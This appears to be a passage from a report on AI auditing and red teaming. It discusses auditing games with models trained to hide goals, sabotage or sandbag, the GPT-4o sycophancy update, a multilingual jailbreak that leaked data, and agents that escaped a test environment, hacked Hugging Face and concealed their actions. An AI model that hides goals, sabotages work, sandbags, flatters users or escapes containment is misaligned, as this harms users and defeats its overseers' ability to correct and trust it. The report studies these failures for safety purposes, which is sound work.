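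Yu and colleagues' experiment with fake news stories came closer to a controlled test, and ChatGPT's help in designing the attacks made no significant difference. Because the experiment used an early chatbot that gave advice, it provides little evidence about current agents that can run the whole attack process themselves.

### Planted flaws and hidden aims

An auditing game makes coverage measurable because, as in a CTF, somebody has planted the answer. If an auditor finds seven of ten planted behaviours, coverage is 70%.

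In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then challenged teams of human researchers to find the goal. It later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

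These percentages are hard to compare with the human teams' results. A human team can play only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. There are also too few expert auditors to recruit enough new teams for a reliable average. An agent can play repeatedly because it starts each game with no memory of the last. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

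A second Anthropic agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious conversations for a person to read.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger set of games in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess when asked directly. Their agent kept a research log and finished with up to ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and just over 50% with the best tools. An auditor given ten guesses about a real model would still have to find out which, if any, was true.

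The agent often made poor use of good evidence. It would run a helpful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. Sometimes it saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as incidental. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore warn against judging a tool only by whether its output contains the answer.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of what a person adds in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two models without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does such audits before Anthropic's real releases, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

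The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but the evidence got lost when it summarised thousands of them. For example, if five conversations out of 2,000 score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.02. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. He could not have read them all in two hours, which would have left him less than four seconds for each.

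The two harmless models happened to behave worse than the models Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to spot. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent's scores alone would have been enough to distinguish all three saboteurs from a released model. They also had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behavior.

Auditors do much worse when someone tries to mislead them. In a game at the UK AI Security Institute, some models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities, and others had odd but harmless habits that looked suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a human team classified only one of five models correctly. With more time and permission to retrain the models, the team got two right, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

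A planted flaw can also be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Whoever plants it has to be able to describe it, so it is the sort of flaw an auditor might think of. Training it into a model may leave traces that a natural flaw would not. The auditor knows there is something to find, as in a CTF. Including harmless models, as Treutlein and Taylor did, at least shows how often auditors raise false alarms.

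### Shared blind spots

If everyone uses the same few models, they may all miss the same flaws. The most prominent advocate of this argument is Kara Sprague, the chief executive of HackerOne, which sells the work of security researchers. In a July 2026 article for Infosecurity Magazine, she warned that attackers would hunt for these shared gaps. She added that a review is not independent when the same model writes, reviews and approves the code. She also argued that running a model a hundred times gives variations of one kind, while thousands of researchers start from different places.

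The worry is sound in principle. Suppose two testers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of flaws will get past both. If they miss the same ones, the second tester adds nothing and 20% get past both. The share of flaws the pair misses therefore depends on how often one tester misses a flaw that the other has also missed, as well as on how good each is alone.

Testers share tools more than they used to. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that 16% of submissions to its bounty programme involved AI in late 2025, when the company began asking, and about 66% did a few months later. But people can use the same tool without getting their ideas from it. *AI Bug Bounty*, by the testing company UNGUESS, describes a survey of the company's own researchers in which 90% used AI every day but almost none used it to suggest where a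 vulnerability might be.

AI tools also differ in what they report. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, describes a report from the vendor Contrast Security in which several AI code-checking tools agreed on only 5% of their findings. This doesn't necessarily refute Sprague, because tools that raise different false alarms will also disagree, and two tools with very different lists could still miss the same serious flaw.

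AuditBench provides more direct evidence because the researchers knew what the agent had missed. One model had a hidden tendency to argue against regulating AI. Using ordinary conversation, the agent did not identify this tendency in any of 16 runs. When it could also use a tool that answers questions about a model's internal workings, it succeeded in 88% of runs. As Sprague would predict, repeating the same approach did not help in this case, but the same agent usually succeeded with a different method.

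Repetition does help sometimes, as it did in Anthropic's hidden-goal game. Each run had a 13% chance of success, and the researchers reached 42% by combining the findings of many runs. If the runs had been independent, four would have had a 43% chance of including a success. Either the runs tended to fail in the same ways, or the agent that combined their findings often overlooked the right answer.

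People share blind spots too. All ten professionals in Lin's study gave up on the old server because their browsers wouldn't open the page. Both versions of ARTEMIS failed on the remote-control page, although they used different models, because neither could click through it. Within each group, the testers missed the same flaw because they had the same equipment.

The professionals' other results further support Sprague's case for variety among people. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which only one or two of them noticed, and nobody found more than 13. In XBOW's 2024 test, by contrast, the senior tester solved about 88 of the 104 challenges, and the other four together added only about three. Variety seems to matter more when testers have to decide where to look. A company that already uses one agent should therefore get more from a tester with different tools and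 experience than from a second copy of the agent or a person who asks the same model for ideas.

### Beginners' work

Automation could also cut off the supply of experts. SANS, a security training company, points out that senior researchers learned when to believe a tool, and when a small flaw might become serious, by spending years tracing requests, reading code and investigating crashes by hand. If agents do the routine work, beginners may never get that practice. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI red teaming, comparing the push to automate it with the earlier automation of content moderation. It argues that tools should support people's proficiency instead of replacing their judgement.

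There are some signs that it is getting harder for newcomers to start out. Sprague acknowledges that easy findings now pay less. HackerOne also now reads reports from researchers with a record of valid findings first, so others wait longer. She says a good newcomer will still be able to rise quickly, but admits that if the platform gets this wrong it will have "built a faster gate".

The bounty platform Intigriti reports the opposite trend. New researchers are joining faster and in larger numbers, probably because AI makes it easier to start, and the proportion of valid reports has stayed the same. But most newcomers to Google's programme never found a valid flaw, so more registrations might not produce more experts.

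None of these sources counts junior jobs or follows beginners for several years. The Cobalt survey suggests that companies still want people involved in testing, but they could hire only experienced staff. Better evidence would be the number of junior testers companies hired each year from 2022 to 2026, and how many could later test an unfamiliar system without help.

Losing some routine work would do beginners little harm. If an agent converts numbers between notations, for example, a beginner has more time to read unfamiliar code. But if the agent also reads the code, the beginner misses the practice that probably builds an expert's memory for patterns.

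Agents' output could also help train beginners. Trainees could read the conversations that an auditing agent has flagged, decide which ones matter, and compare their decisions with those of someone like Bowman. In a week, they might see more kinds of failure than a tester working alone would see in months. But this trains them to judge possible failures that an agent has already flagged. ARTEMIS could exploit flaws once it had a hint about where to look, so the scarcer skill is suspecting a flaw without a hint. To learn that, trainees would also need to search systems that no agent has already searched.

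## Case reports of what AI safety testing caught and missed

Testers who aren't told where to look start with the kinds of failure they already have in mind. Many AI testers learned these from computer security, and critics argue that this background makes them watch for attackers and neglect the people a product harms in ordinary use. Case reports are the most direct way to check that argument, but many come from the companies involved, which choose what to disclose.

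### Intrusion and abuse

In August 2019 Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told a conference of academic security researchers that they had spent their careers on the smaller part of the problem. Goerzen and Coleman describe his slide, a triangle with a small tip labelled "InfoSec" and a wide base labelled "Abuse". He defined abuse as "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm".

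A man who breaks into his former girlfriend's account commits an intrusion. If he instead opens a new account every day to send her threats, every feature works as designed, and a penetration test of the messaging service would find nothing wrong. Stamos said that abuse causes the vast majority of the harm people suffer from technology, a claim the triangle illustrated but did not measure.

Five months earlier, a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, had broadcast on Facebook the first 17 minutes of an attack in which he murdered 51 people. He had not hacked the company, and Goerzen and Coleman blame how moderators, detection software and the gunman's supporters interacted, a subject the security industry had little to say about. Stamos wanted security specialists to work with social scientists and the communities that suffer abuse.

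AI red teaming already covers more of what Stamos calls abuse than traditional security testing did, because testers try to make models help with fraud, propaganda and weapons. But abuse in this sense involves an abuser, and a chatbot can give a frightened person bad advice without anyone meaning harm.

### Harms that an attack success rate leaves out

Suppose 1,000 people attack a chatbot and 20% of them get a harmful output. Meanwhile, 10 million people use it for everyday questions, and it harms 0.01% of them.

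| | Attackers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share with a harmful result | 20% | 0.01% |
| Harmful results | 200 | 1,000 |
| Independent tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | 14 | About 30,000 |

The 20% attack success rate covers only the 200 cases. Halving it would prevent 100 harmful results, as would cutting the rate among ordinary users by only a tenth.

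These figures don't settle which group deserves more attention, because the harms may differ in severity. If an attacker's case is on average ten times as harmful as an ordinary user's, the attackers' 200 cases do more harm in total than the ordinary users' 1,000. One person who learns how to make a weapon could do more damage than all the others together.

The last row matters for the argument about security culture because the two problems differ in how hard they are to find. A tester can expose the problem involving attackers in an hour, but would need about 30,000 ordinary conversations to have a good chance of seeing the other one, and would then have to recognise it. Testers with no background in security would also find attacks easier to study, so a gap in testing does not by itself show that the testers' training caused it.

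### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of a problem its testing missed. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

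OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the problem probably arose. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

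The company had tested the update in several ways before release:

- Standard test sets covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- A small number of users tried the new version in a comparison known as an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.
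- Staff who knew the company's standards well spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought it felt slightly off.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before release measured it, and the staff who talked to the model were more concerned about its tone and style. Managers had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. They released it, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the staff's impressions, or "vibe checks".

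What AI red teaming inherited from security explains part of this. The tests that could block an OpenAI release mainly covered malicious use, but this update could do harm without a malicious user. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Some testers did notice that something had changed, but they lacked a definite suspicion and enough authority to act on it.

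The flaw hypothesis methodology of the 1970s would have helped with the suspicion that the model felt off. It would have required a tester to write down a possible flaw, such as "the new version agrees with users more often than the old one". The tester could then have checked it by counting how often each version went along with a list of mistaken opinions. That hypothesis is easier to think of now than it was in April 2025, but the company had already been discussing the risk.

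OpenAI missed the problem mostly because it used people's approval both to train the model and, in the A/B test, to judge whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Commercial pressure may also have made the good ratings more persuasive, because a company wants a product that people like. OpenAI's account doesn't discuss this, and no independent investigator has examined the decision.

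OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let poor behaviour block a release even when the only evidence was someone's judgement. This gives testers' tacit knowledge more weight but risks delaying good updates because of groundless hunches. The company could find out how far to trust its testers by recording each hunch before release and checking later whether users ran into the problem.

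### Conversations that last for months

Sycophancy became obvious in three days because it affected so many people at once. Emotional dependence develops slowly, and each message may look harmless. Suppose a man asks a chatbot every night whether his partner still loves him, and it reassures him. After 60 nights he has stopped talking to his friends about the relationship, but a judge that scored each reply separately would pass all 60.

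OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's tendency to reflect a user's mood, but the company had not made this work part of its pre-release checks. By April 2025 OpenAI had also worked with the MIT Media Lab on a randomised trial of chatbot use that followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. However, the researchers did not assign how much each person used it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use instead of resulting from it.

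A trial like this can detect harm that no collection of test prompts would reveal, but it is slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. A six-month study of dependence would have spanned two or three versions of the model, and its results would have come too late to stop the release of any of them. An AI agent playing a lonely user could simulate 60 nights of conversation in an hour, which would show how the model's replies change over time but not how they affect a person.

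In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. The usual tests can't reveal this problem because they use single prompts.

Outdated assumptions about users also contributed. OpenAI said it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus because people had asked for it much less a year earlier. A company that updates its threat model only when it learns of new attackers can miss a change in how its customers use the product. When OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared in April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A harm that reached one in 10,000 of them would have affected 50,000 people.

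OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since a company that wants people to return has little reason to treat frequent use as a warning sign. Goerzen and Coleman make a similar point about social media, where companies promote whatever holds people's attention. But OpenAI's published accounts don't show that such a motive kept these tests out of its process. Slow harms are hard to measure, which is enough to explain much of the gap, but not why the company left out the research it already had.

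### Testing for bias across Asia

Singapore's government tried to test ordinary use directly. In November 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. The experts looked for cultural bias in four language models, in English and in their own languages. The organisers told them to write as an ordinary user would, for example by asking how to raise concerns about a colleague who might soon become pregnant. They told them not to ask for a story about a woman who fails at work because women are less capable, since that request demands the bias.

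Participants had first met online to discuss which prejudices mattered in each country. India's experts added caste, which is not a category in the American bias test the organisers started from. Vietnam's experts pointed out that age prejudice in their country tends to work against the young. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) says that participants then flagged 2,209 responses, of which trained annotators accepted 1,335 (60%). A later online round with 308 people had almost the same acceptance rate.

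Flattering questions worked particularly well. A model that might have refused to name a country's poorest city or ugliest people would readily name the richest or the prettiest. In one case a participant asked for two short pitches arguing that foreign staff should dress like their Japanese colleagues, one for a male co-founder and one for a female co-founder. The man's pitch appealed to competitiveness, and the woman's to morale and inclusion. A tester looking for an attack would have found nothing wrong with the request and might have missed the difference between the answers.

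IMDA's results support the claim that experts looking for bias can easily find it with ordinary-looking requests, but not its broader conclusion that cultural bias is not uncommon in everyday use. The organisers taught participants strategies for producing bias and gave them points for succeeding. Some requests forced the model to choose, for example by asking it to name, in one word, the Indian state that a neighbour who cooked smelly food came from. IMDA acknowledged that some wording was leading and suggested swapping the order of the options, because a model that always picks the first one may have no preference between the groups. To find out how often ordinary users encounter bias, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations, with users' permission.

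The scoring also shaped the results. A success earned three points if it took one prompt, two points for two prompts and one point for three. The organisers allowed no more than three prompts, so a bias that emerged over twenty messages would have earned nothing. They wanted material for an automated benchmark, which is easier to build from single prompts. The finding that 86.1% of successes took only one prompt therefore reflects the rules as much as the models.

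Non-English prompts accounted for 69.4% of the successes. Safeguards may have been weaker in those languages, but participants were also more fluent in them, and the report doesn't give the number of failed attempts in each language.

Earlier testers had missed many of these biases mainly because of their own culture, national more than professional. Someone who has never lived in India is unlikely to test for caste, whatever methods they know. An English-speaking team of sociologists would have had much the same trouble.

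The contest's next edition moved back towards security. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag contest in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make simulated apps leak protected data. Leaks are a real danger and much easier to score than stereotypes, so the change doesn't show that the organisers had lost interest in bias. They also kept the contest multilingual. One participant spent over an hour and used 58 techniques to get the data out of an app in English, but the same app leaked it immediately when asked a simple question in Khmer. This was a single comparison, and what the participant learned in one language could have helped in the other, but an English-only contest would not have revealed the weakness.

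### Too much security or too little

Critics of AI red teaming disagree about whether it took too much from computer security or too little. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed recent exercises and the research literature and found no settled view of what AI red teaming covers or how it relates to red teaming in cybersecurity. They think it is useful as a broad label for ways of reducing harm, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that look protective without making anyone much safer. They also offer a bank of questions for people planning an exercise.

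*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, by Gillespie and colleagues, draws attention to the values and working conditions behind the tests. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm before anyone can search for it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had not included sycophancy in the tests that could block a release.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that red teams should examine whole projects, not only finished models, and consider long-term effects such as changes in how users behave. It also recommends that AI testers learn more from security, especially about continuous monitoring and incident response, but concedes that these practices may not transfer well because AI systems behave less predictably than ordinary software.

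Singh and colleagues likewise think AI testers borrowed too narrowly. They compare traditional red teaming with research on disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. That research traced failures to routine decisions as well as faulty parts. Public AI testing events, by contrast, usually give people a system a company has already built and ask them to make it misbehave.

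These critics mostly object to hunting for flaws in a finished product, but the wider red-team tradition also questions plans. A red team reviewing the GPT-4o update before training could have asked what a model would learn from users' thumbs-up ratings. A fairly obvious answer is that it would learn to please users. It is still unknown whether reviewing plans finds enough problems to justify the time, because the critics don't compare projects with and without such reviews.

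### What security habits caught

Microsoft's AI red team uses a security team's vocabulary, so its work is a good test of the claim that security people see only attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how the team also used threat modelling to examine how a chatbot responds to a user in distress and whether an image generator shows gender bias. In another case, the team found a flaw that testers would have missed if they had only typed requests to the model. An AI product for processing video relied on an outdated component, which could have let an attacker use the product to reach internal systems.

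Outsiders have also used hackers' methods to expose harms other than intrusion. Goerzen and Coleman give the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that showed in 2016 how advertisers could use Facebook's targeting system to hide housing advertisements from certain groups. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews and her colleagues took apart DNA-testing software used in criminal trials and showed that it was prone to false positives. In both cases, as in the L0pht's campaign against Microsoft, outsiders demonstrated a problem that the company had not dealt with.

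Intrusion has also become a more serious AI safety problem. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents were seeking information they needed for a task. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) adds that OpenAI's agents hacked into companies that summer, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done.

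The containment had failed, but an outside investigation, which is a standard security practice, helped establish what had happened. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Their report showed the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved, though they called their investigation brief. An AI company that moved all its testers from testing for intrusion to testing for everyday harms would be badly prepared for the next incident of this kind.

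### Whether alignment needs a security mindset

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that alignment researchers need more than a talent for imagining attacks.

Yudkowsky called that talent ordinary paranoia. An engineer who has it worries that an intruder will steal the file of users' passwords, and so restricts access to it. One with what he called a security mindset looks for a design that relies on fewer assumptions, such as storing only a scrambled form of each password, so that a stolen file is of little use. By this standard, most red teaming is ordinary paranoia, however skilled the testers are. The Air Force's advisers made a similar argument in 1972, when they gave up on patching holes and asked for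 a new design.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the researcher Quintin Pope argued that lessons from computer security transfer poorly to machine learning. Security is hard largely because intelligent attackers look for the weakest point, he argued, and a model in training isn't necessarily working against its developers. Yudkowsky's side answers that even without hostile intent, a powerful enough search for high scores will find the gaps in whatever its designers chose to measure, much as an attacker would.

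The GPT-4o update partly supports both sides. Nobody attacked the model, but training pushed it toward answers that users rated highly and that weren't good for them, as Yudkowsky would expect. However, OpenAI noticed within days and restored the old version, which is how ordinary engineering is supposed to work. Which side is right depends on whether later failures will be as visible and as easy to reverse, so that developers can learn from them. Agents that try to hide what they did are a reason to doubt that they will be, although people found out in that case too.

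### Testers who depend on the company

Testers need to be able to tell people about inconvenient findings. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not disclose its specific reasons.

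The researchers dispute this. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR, said the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only orally, was the way he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property and called the reason a pretext. Wang said OpenAI objected to her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, the three write that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. They also write that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

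Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and METR declined to comment. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could also discourage other staff from speaking up. The letter warns that colleagues who don't know what is allowed will stop raising concerns or talking to outside experts. OpenAI shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. One recommendation was that OpenAI keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

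In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, and it had not done so. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the organisations' access was much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

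OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It also said it was giving the assessors some of its most sensitive tools and models. A company has good reasons to control who sees those, and there is no standard yet for this kind of assessment.

Still, the restrictions matter for misses like the one OpenAI described in 2025. Before the GPT-4o update, the scores looked good, but a few testers had the impression that something was wrong. An outside assessor who saw the scores but did not speak to those testers would probably have approved the release.
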